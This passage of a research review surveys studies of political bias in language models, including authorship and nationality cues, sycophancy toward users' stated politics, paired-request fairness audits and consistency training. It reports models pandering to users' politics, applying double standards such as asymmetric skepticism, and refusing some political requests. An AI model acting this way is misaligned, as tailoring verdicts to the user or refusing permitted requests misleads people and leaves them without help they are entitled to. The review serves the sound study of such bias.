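The second premise is strongest for specific claims. A model's statement that vaccines work will contradict people who say they don't, whatever their party. But denial on the far right is little evidence about most conservative arguments, and expert consensus on some other question could favour the right. Hagendorff cites the results of Fulay and colleagues as support, and 11 of their 12 truth-trained combinations did lean left, as predicted. However, the preference for right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty conflicts with the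 claim that honesty must always push a model to the left.

There is evidence on both sides of the third premise. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shifted left after this later training. But Lerner and Yvon compared five models before and after later training and found that their perplexities for the party groups in the European Parliament were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 or higher), so the models' greater familiarity with some parties came from their initial training. Both findings can be true, because a model's opinions may change while its familiarity with different parties' language stays the same.

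Even if all three premises were right, they would not justify uneven fallacy labels. A model can think that a conclusion is true and still recognise that an argument for it fails, as Qwen3-14B usually did when it reasoned step by step. Honesty requires a model to flag a defence of vaccination that only cites a film star, just as it should flag the same appeal from an opponent of vaccination. Harmlessness is more likely than honesty to interfere with even labelling, because a model trained to avoid supporting offensive views may hesitate to call an argument for one non-fallacious. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, some models gave low grades to well-written essays with stereotyped conclusions, which may be an example of this.

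### Telling factual differences from preference

A model may flag one party's arguments more often because that party cites more false statistics or unqualified experts, or because the model is biased toward the other party and judges equally good arguments from the first more harshly. Belief bias complicates this distinction because a model can correctly identify a conclusion as false and, for that reason, wrongly reject a valid argument for it.

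Researchers can use syllogisms to detect when a conclusion's content has distorted a judgment of validity, since facts about the world don't affect validity, but they cannot always tell what caused the distortion. Bertolazzi and colleagues' results must involve the models' knowledge, because a claim like "dogs are cats" has almost no political significance. Gampa and colleagues' participants may have been influenced by what they believed about taxes, by what they wanted to be true, or by both.

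The pairs of political statements that Fulay and colleagues used also cannot separate the two explanations, because a left-leaning statement about energy may differ from its right-leaning counterpart in both accuracy and values, and a higher score could reflect either. Perplexity measures familiarity, not factual accuracy or preference.

Matched designs better isolate the effect of a conclusion's content, especially when they use invented material. The 1979 death-penalty experiment used invented studies, so researchers could reverse the results without changing the methods. Baron and Jost object that people could still bring in their earlier beliefs about deterrence. That objection applies less to Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with the invented Dr. Soriel Anvik, because the model had no earlier beliefs about him.

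A researcher could combine these methods to test fallacy labels. They would first have a model rate, in separate conversations, how likely each of a large set of political conclusions is to be true. They would then pair left- and right-leaning conclusions with equal ratings and write a good and a bad argument for each, using the same argument scheme. If the model still wrongly flagged more of one side's good arguments, its beliefs about the conclusions could not explain the gap. If the gap appeared only in unpaired arguments, belief bias would be the likelier cause. The researcher would then have to check the model's beliefs against outside evidence, because a political lean could have shaped those too.

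## Experiments that vary who is speaking or asking

A model that checks an argument may also have information about who wrote it and who wants it checked, and either could affect its verdict. Information about the writer is a source cue if it doesn't change the reasoning. For example, a hasty generalisation is equally weak whether a senator or a student makes it. But if an engineer calls a bridge unsafe based on her own inspection, her profession is part of the argument, and a labeller using Walton's critical questions must consider it. A fair test therefore needs arguments whose quality does not depend on the author.

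### Human and AI authorship labels

The experiment closest to fallacy labelling is in *Label Over Logic?* by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026). They showed news comments from CoCoLoFa to 505 people in the United States. Each participant rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments, half of them fallacious, from 1 to 5. Four groups saw different authorship labels on the same comments, and a fifth saw none. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

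| Authorship label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

A human label made bad reasoning look almost a point better but made little difference to the ratings of good comments, which averaged 3.84. If low ratings counted as fallacy flags, people would have had a lower detection rate for "human" comments but about the same false-positive rate. Participants who saw either label that put the human first finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean that they read less carefully.

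GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. Their ratings varied slightly with the label overall, but no two labels differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. The labels also didn't change how much the models marked down fallacies. The models differed much more from each other: Gemini rated good comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. The gap was about 1.4 for people who saw no label. So although the labels had little effect on their ratings, GPT-5.2 and Claude were only about half as good as those people at telling good comments from fallacious ones.

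The study measures judgments of fallacious reasoning with ratings rather than yes-or-no labels. It does not test political evenhandedness. Nahar and colleagues chose 48 articles on relatively neutral subjects, such as digital rights and culture, and checked them for political content by hand and with two language models. The source labels distinguished people from AI rather than Democrats from Republicans.

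### The author's nationality

Source cues had a much larger effect on models in an experiment on contested topics. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*), used 4,800 short statements on 24 subjects, including vaccines, health care and the war in Ukraine. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote the statements, and each model then rated its agreement with all of them under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no author in one condition. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

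When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. In their preprint, Germani and Spitale found that all four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, the drops were 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

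One statement called for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek's agreement with it was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the model seems to have reacted to the mismatch between the author and the opinion. The effect varied by subject. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese and slightly less when the author was American.

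A similar mismatch could arise in domestic politics, such as when a Republican argues for gun control, but the experiment did not include party labels. It also measured agreement with statements rather than the quality of reasoning.

The two experiments differ in topics, labels, questions and models, so they cannot show which difference explains the conflicting results. A useful next step would be to put party labels on political comments and ask Nahar and colleagues' question about logical accuracy.

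Spitale told the University of Zurich that language models should assist reasoning but never act as judges. That advice assumes people would judge better, but in the experiment with authorship labels, it was the people whose ratings changed with the label.

### Progressive and conservative users

Tests of a model's political lean usually give it no information about the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined what happens when the prompt states the user's politics. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2026, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and others used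 the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

| Information about the user | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models, all of which moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the user was a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match another. The average shift was 0.081 toward a conservative user and 0.010 toward a progressive one, a ratio of about 8.0.

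The models' answers were already close to the Democratic ones, so they had less room to move left, and the ratio does not mean that models are eight times as sycophantic toward conservatives. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive prompt raised the Democratic share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%. From the same starting point, the conservative prompt lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero. By this rough calculation, the shifts were about equal in proportion to the room available. The ratio also depends on the method, since a different statistical model of the same answers put it at about 13.

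Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default prompt, which gives no information about the user, isn't neutral. They asked models to guess which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with the default prompt, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. When asked who was probably asking, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Part of a model's apparent left lean may therefore come from adapting its answers to what a left-leaning academic would want to hear.

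A smaller test provides evidence against this being the whole explanation. The user was a student, an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey. The answers barely changed for the student and moved slightly to the right for the other two, by less than a tenth as much as for a conservative Republican, so the lean was not limited to academic users. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept as a likely contributor.

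The audit measures survey answers, not fallacy labels, but it complicates any claim about a model's default lean. Gubelmann and Karray's bias scores, for example, describe how models judge arguments when given no information about the user. If the same sycophancy affects judgments of reasoning, a small lean toward the left could disappear or reverse for a conservative user.

### Stated identity, stated opinion and choice of words

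A user can reveal a political side without arguing for anything. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of identity and opinion. They gave 13 models 450 short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question and asked for an opinion. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion, and some had both or neither. Three language models scored the political stance of each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

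All 13 models shifted when they were given only the user's identity, but models that shifted more with identity tended to shift less with opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 differed by 15.8 points between right- and left-leaning identities, yet moved 5.2 points against users' stated opinions. Llama-3.3-70B differed by 4.6 points between identities and moved 10.3 points toward the stated opinions. A test that supplied only opinions would make Kimi look resistant to sycophancy.

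The effects of identity could also be harder to see. The judges found that 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, compared with 30% when it had the user's identity and 38% when it had the user's opinion. However, the instructions described the reader as a user with the given background, which may have encouraged the model to tailor its answers. The experiment also measured the stance of commentary, and a question about whether one argument is fallacious would leave less room for the stance to vary.

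Users also reveal their politics through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same policy questions using terms associated with opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

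This is a problem for swap tests that exchange only the party names, because real arguments from the two sides use different words. Those words are not exact synonyms, though, and a labeller might reasonably object to a loaded term that assumes part of what the arguer needs to prove.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Only ideology had a large and consistent effect. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, and by less for the commercial models released in 2026 (0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna). These figures again measure the models' stance, not how they apply fallacy labels.

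### Users who argue their case

A person who asks a model to check an argument may also defend it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org with a language model in place of the opponent. The study tested four Qwen and Llama models and recorded whether each accepted the user's argument. By the last turn, the models accepted 39.0% of arguments from left-wing users, 15.5% from right-wing users and 3.3% from radical-right users.

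Those users chose their own topics and positions, and some argued better than others. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore ran controlled debates in which simulated users with different politics defended both sides of the same propositions.

| Politics of the simulated user | Accepted when defending the progressive position | Accepted when defending the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
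| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |

The position made a large difference, but the user's politics still mattered when the position was the same. After statistical adjustment, left-wing users had an advantage of 13.6 percentage points over ordinary right-wing users and 27.5 points over radical right-wing users.

This experiment comes closer than a survey to testing how models judge arguments, but accepting an argument is not the same as finding no fallacy in it. The users also gave different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might call it state overreach. The models may have preferred the reason rather than the person giving it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who is speaking.

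The results seem to conflict with those of Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models' answers shifted most for conservative users. But those users only stated their politics and asked a question, while the simulated debaters tried to persuade the model with arguments shaped by their values. The studies also tested different models. A model might give a conservative user a conservative answer to a survey question and still not be swayed by a conservative argument.

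Retraining could change the lean in the debates. Elbouanani and colleagues retrained two of the models on matching sets of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. For Qwen3-8B, the left's advantage over the right was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 8.6 and 0.1. This is strong evidence that training text can cause a model to accept one political side's arguments more often than the other's.

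### ChatGPT users during the 2026 midterms

The effect on actual users may be much smaller than the experiments with explicit labels suggest, because few people state their party when they ask a question. A chatbot can still infer it, and *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted their answers to simulated users who showed their politics in conversation without stating them.

Princeton University researchers tested this in a field audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states sent election questions from their own accounts. They sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting. Two language models then rated the answers from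 −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which ones used memory.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Memory also made answers differ in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

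Some individual differences were larger. One Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for to protect democracy, and the answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes its analysis as preliminary. It measured the slant of political information and did not test how ChatGPT judges arguments. Turning memory off may not have made users anonymous, because the model often still had access to their names and approximate locations.

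### Political personas in content moderation

Developers can also give a model a political identity by instructing it to answer as a particular kind of person, called a persona. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how personas affect hate-speech detection. They had models answer a political questionnaire under 200,000 invented personas, selected the most politically extreme ones, and had models classify posts and memes under those personas.

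Giving a model a persona hardly changed its overall accuracy. On a general hate-speech dataset, Llama-3.1-70B classified 78.0% of posts correctly without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had marked as hateful, the same model's results depended heavily on its persona.

| Target of the hateful post | Flagged under left-wing personas | Flagged under right-wing personas |
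|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With either kind of persona, the model was better at detecting attacks on the persona's own side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts under left-wing personas, whichever group the posts attacked.

These are hate-speech labels, but the result suggests that a persona might also make a model quicker to find fallacies in criticism of the persona's side, and that an overall accuracy score could hide this. Civelli and colleagues could not compare false-positive rates on the political posts, because all of them were hateful. They also chose extreme personas, so mildly partisan ones might have less effect.

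Assigning a centrist persona may not prevent sycophancy either. Fu and colleagues gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas. The choice of persona changed the models' usual stance, but using a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much a user's identity or opinion shifted the answers.

### Why a swap test can miss differences between users

A model's verdict on an argument can depend both on the argument and on the information it has about the user. A swap test compares the verdicts on an argument and its politically swapped version for the same user. To find out whether two users get the same verdict, a researcher has to give the model the same argument and change only the user. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

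Suppose a labeller that panders to users checks good arguments for a bridge-repair bill. Its invented false-positive rates are:

| User | Bill from a Democratic senator | Bill from a Republican senator |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 15% | 15% |
| Progressive | 10% | 20% |
| Conservative | 20% | 10% |

The labeller passes a swap test that gives no information about the user if every verdict for an unknown user stays the same when the parties are exchanged. With equal numbers of progressive and conservative users, its average false-positive rate is also the same for both parties, at 15%. Yet each user sees the other party's good arguments wrongly flagged twice as often as their own party's. A company that audits its model with paired political requests could miss this difference unless it repeats the requests for different users.

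Even a swap test for every user can miss a problem. Another labeller might wrongly flag 10% of good arguments when the user is progressive and 20% when the user is conservative, whichever party introduced the bill. Swapping the parties would never change its verdict, but conservative users would get false flags at twice the rate.

That can produce a gap between the parties if people mostly check arguments for their own side. Suppose the two groups of users are the same size and 80% of the arguments each group submits favour its own party. The labeller's false-positive rate is then 18% on Republican arguments (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%) and 12% on Democratic ones. If people mostly submit their opponents' arguments, hoping to refute them, Democratic arguments get the higher rate instead.

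These cases are hypothetical. The experiments on users measured survey answers, policy commentary, acceptance of arguments and the slant of election information, but not whether fallacy labels vary with the user. A direct test could give a model each bridge argument with no information about the user, with a progressive user and with a conservative user. The model could reasonably explain its verdict differently to each user, but the verdict should be the same. The test should also vary whether the user claims to have written the argument or attributes it to an opponent, because a sycophantic model may judge a user's own draft more leniently.

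## Audits that compare paired political requests

A model may also favour one side in what it writes for people. Paired-request audits check for this by giving a model the same task for two opposing positions and comparing the results. These audits don't involve labelling fallacies, but they cover newer models than the party-swap experiments do, and some of their measures are close to fallacy labelling.

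### How the method works

To test a model on the minimum wage, an auditor would:

1. write a request that either side might make, such as "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should...";
2. complete it once with "rise" and once with "stay the same";
3. send the two requests in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other;
4. have a grader, usually another language model, compare the answers using a written rubric;
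5. repeat this for many topics and kinds of request, and report the share of pairs that pass.

Audits that compare paired political essays need a grader, because two essays always differ and the grader has to decide which differences matter. The result therefore depends on the rubric and the grader as well as on the model. A swap test of fallacy labels needs no grader, because anyone can see whether two verdicts match.

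### Anthropic's and OpenAI's audits

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied the method to six models in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The nine types of task included persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- *Even-handedness*: does the model help both sides in similar depth and with evidence of similar strength? Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
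- *Opposing perspectives*: does an answer acknowledge the other side's arguments?
- *Refusals*: does the model decline the request?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often (46% of answers), and Llama 4 refused most often (9%). The even-handedness scores don't measure which side got the worse answer, so a model that scored 94% might have given conservatives the worse answer in all the remaining pairs or in half of them.

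Anthropic had a conflict of interest, since it tested its own models and used one of them as the grader. However, it ranked two competitors slightly above its own models and released its prompts so that others could repeat the test. The conditions also differed between models. Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, called for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

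Newer Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's audit, used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored each answer separately from 0 (no bias) to 1, without comparing it to the others. The scores covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

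The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer results from this test.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that one political response in ten was biased.

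### Matched topics from the left and right

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues, mainly at the Center for AI Safety, looked for subtler differences. They put together 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to describe every subject as good, bad, right and wrong in separate requests, each with five wordings, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

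For *Sentiment Consistency*, a judge model rates the differences in tone and framing between the two answers as absent, slight or frequent. For *Helpfulness Consistency*, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The name *Helpfulness Consistency* is misleading because the judge never compares the two sides. A model that helped only the left could get the same score as one that was partially helpful to both sides.

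Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on some of the models. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
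| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

The sentiment judge uses a list of 38 techniques, including familiar fallacies such as the straw man, the personal attack and false causality. The technique closest to uneven fallacy labelling is "asymmetric skepticism", demanding rigorous proof for one side's claims while accepting the other side's at face value. A labeller would be doing this if it presumed that only one party's experts were biased.

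In the study's main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a critique of Christianity that listed ten kinds of harm, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Phan and colleagues label this asymmetric skepticism, among other things. It is a clear double standard in what the model will criticise, not in how it judges arguments. A closer example would be a model that requests sources for a column supporting gun control but accepts an equally unsourced column against it. The published scores combine all 38 techniques, so they don't show how common asymmetric skepticism is.

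Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism, as the left-wing subject, with rugged individualism, and the audit compares the model's answers about how good each one is. People on the left use "systemic racism" for something they oppose, so a fair model has good reason to answer the two requests differently. Other pairs, such as drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs, involve policies whose results researchers can study, and the evidence may favour one of them. A perfect consistency score is therefore not an ideal target.

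### Training a model to be consistent

The last row of the table shows the result of Political Consistency Training. Phan and colleagues trained a model on about 1,000 prompts using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. Half of the prompts asked the model to say how good or bad a left- or right-wing position was. The reward ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

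The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two answers on each topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed the new answer on a five-point scale between them, where 3 was the midpoint, and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was:

reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer got 4 balance points at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. It also got 3 helpfulness points if it was substantive, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was broken. The reward was the product of the two scores, which keeps the model from earning a high reward by being vague. A substantive answer earned 12 at the midpoint and 6 one step away, while an evasive answer at the midpoint earned 4.

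The training judge and the final test judge used the same list of techniques, so some of the improvement may come from learning that rubric. But the training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which has quite different requests. Instructions alone were less effective. Adding Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%.

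Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so rewarding the midpoint is a political choice. The midpoint also depends on how strongly each of the two answers is slanted. If Gemini wrote strongly left-wing answers and only mildly right-wing ones, the midpoint would lean left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They checked that Gemini's paired answers were clearly different and almost never slanted the wrong way, but this does not show that the two slants were equally strong.

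This kind of reward would not suit fallacy labels. An appeal to a talk-show host's authority is no less fallacious when the parties disagree about the policy. Training a labeller to be consistent would mean rewarding it for correctly judging both versions of a matched argument.

### Tests by the Washington Post and in Sweden

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political subjects. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, summarises the result for the University of Michigan: ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that presented only a left-leaning position:

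| Model | Only left-leaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Half the time, even Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only the left-leaning position. Grok gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's public views. These figures describe the answers models give when nobody asks them to argue for a side. They don't separate bias from accuracy, because on some questions the evidence may support only one position.

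Before Sweden's September election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied how models write about policy proposals by default and when asked to take a side. They combined 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs. Each request had a neutral version, a version calling the proposal a good idea and a version calling it a bad idea. They sent 24,717 requests in Swedish to each of six models, for a total of 148,302.

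The models usually argued for the side they were given. They supported the proposal in 83–93% of answers to positive requests and opposed it in 97–99% of answers to negative ones. Some proposals were left-wing and others right-wing, so this gap is not a political lean.

Answers to the neutral requests varied more. ChatGPT's model mostly gave balanced answers on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok 4.3 mostly gave purely supportive answers on 50. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83.

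No model mostly opposed any proposal in the neutral condition. This may be partly due to the wording of the requests, since one of the study's neutral examples is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support.

All six models scored closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction. The distance measure also favours parties with moderate answers. A model that is always neutral scores 0 on every proposal, which puts it one point from a party that "agrees" and two points from a party that "completely agrees". Bruinsma and colleagues used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all the texts, and had not finished checking its classifications against those of human coders.

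### Swapping countries in international conflicts

Unlike most of these audits, *Poli-Bias* measures how much two answers would differ for reasons unrelated to politics. Its scenarios describe one country committing a possible crime against another, such as an attack on civilians, and each has a second version with the countries reversed. Seven open models classified the act under international law, rated its severity, defended the attacker or defended the target, producing 5,600 pairs of answers. A judge scored each pair from 0 to 15 for differences in wording, perceived severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

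The contested pairs involved countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The control pairs used invented countries or ones without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated the two countries less evenly in the contested pairs than in the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). The researchers also reworded the opening sentence without swapping the countries. Swapping the countries produced more unevenness than rewording did, by 1.24 points for the contested pairs and 0.57 for the controls. Ordinary inconsistency therefore explains much, but not all, of the raw score.

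The legal task resembles fallacy labelling because the model has to decide whether fixed facts meet a category's definition. Three of the seven models were most uneven on this task. However, the labels were crimes rather than fallacies, and the sides were countries rather than domestic parties.

### Why the audits rank models differently

Anthropic's audit and the one by Phan and colleagues have four older models in common:

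| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness score | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four models in Anthropic's audit but first on both of Phan and colleagues' measures, probably mainly because the measures define fairness differently. Anthropic's grader checks for similar depth and evidence, while Phan and colleagues' sentiment judge also checks for small differences in tone, emphasis and blame. Their helpfulness score is higher for direct answers, whether or not the model treats both sides alike.

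The results also depend on the wording of the requests. When Phan and colleagues asked models to "tell me how good" something was, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Sentiment Consistency of the seven frontier models they tested (44.8%). When they asked for a paragraph describing how good it was, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest (29.2%), while Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose from 18.0% to 70.0%. Two auditors who each used one of these wordings could reach opposite conclusions about which model is fairer.

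Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's test when Anthropic ran it and 90% when Phan and colleagues did. Anthropic used Claude's system prompt, while Phan and colleagues left it out and used a different grader.

GPT-5.5 passed 90% of the pairs in Anthropic's paired audit, but it gave only the left-leaning position in 80% of its answers in the Washington Post's test. These results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still lean left when nobody requests a side. Someone who asks whether an argument is fallacious isn't requesting a side, so a model's default lean may matter more for fallacy labels than its skill at writing for both sides, though no audit has tested this.

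### How far to trust models as graders

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models judge some of the same answers. On even-handedness, the grader agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These figures look less impressive after allowing for chance. The six models passed about 90% of pairs on average, and two graders that each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.56 for 92% agreement and 0.67 for 94%, which is moderate to good agreement on a difficult judgment.

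The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user asked, or one side got a much more persuasive case. The two graders had the same rubric but evidently weighted its parts differently.

Phan and colleagues compared four judges, and the model they trained came first on average under all four. But which of the six rescored frontier models came out best depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked themselves first, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Mistral Medium 3.5 first and itself last. The margins at the top were mostly small, so this is weak evidence of self-preference, but it is a good reason not to read much into narrow leads.

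Graders can agree perfectly and still share a slant. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs of answers, the left gets the worse answer in 100 and the right gets the worse answer in another 100. Two graders flag the same 140 pairs, 90 from the first group and 50 from the second. They agree on all 1,000 pairs, but they miss 50 cases of unfairness to the right and only 10 to the left. They would rate the model as evenhanded in 86% of pairs instead of 80%, and anyone who counted the flagged pairs by side would wrongly conclude that it treats the left worse.

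A shared slant is plausible because developers train models on similar text and in similar ways. For example, all three public reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested preferred left-leaning statements. People may agree less than models because they are careless, or because raters with different politics notice different kinds of unfairness. Anthropic does not report its raters' politics.

The same problem arises with the judge in Phan and colleagues' study, whose task is closer to fallacy labelling. It has to recognise straw men and personal attacks in political writing, so if it spots them more readily in text that favours one side, its consistency scores will be wrong. Using those scores as evidence of fair labelling would then be circular.

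Hiding the political identities, as *Poli-Bias* does, is a better check than adding more graders. Comparing the judge with human annotators also helps. In that study, two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.75 with each other, while the main judge's agreement with them was 0.50. The sample deliberately included difficult cases. On the randomly chosen half, agreement was 0.81 between the annotators and 0.69 between the judge and the annotators.

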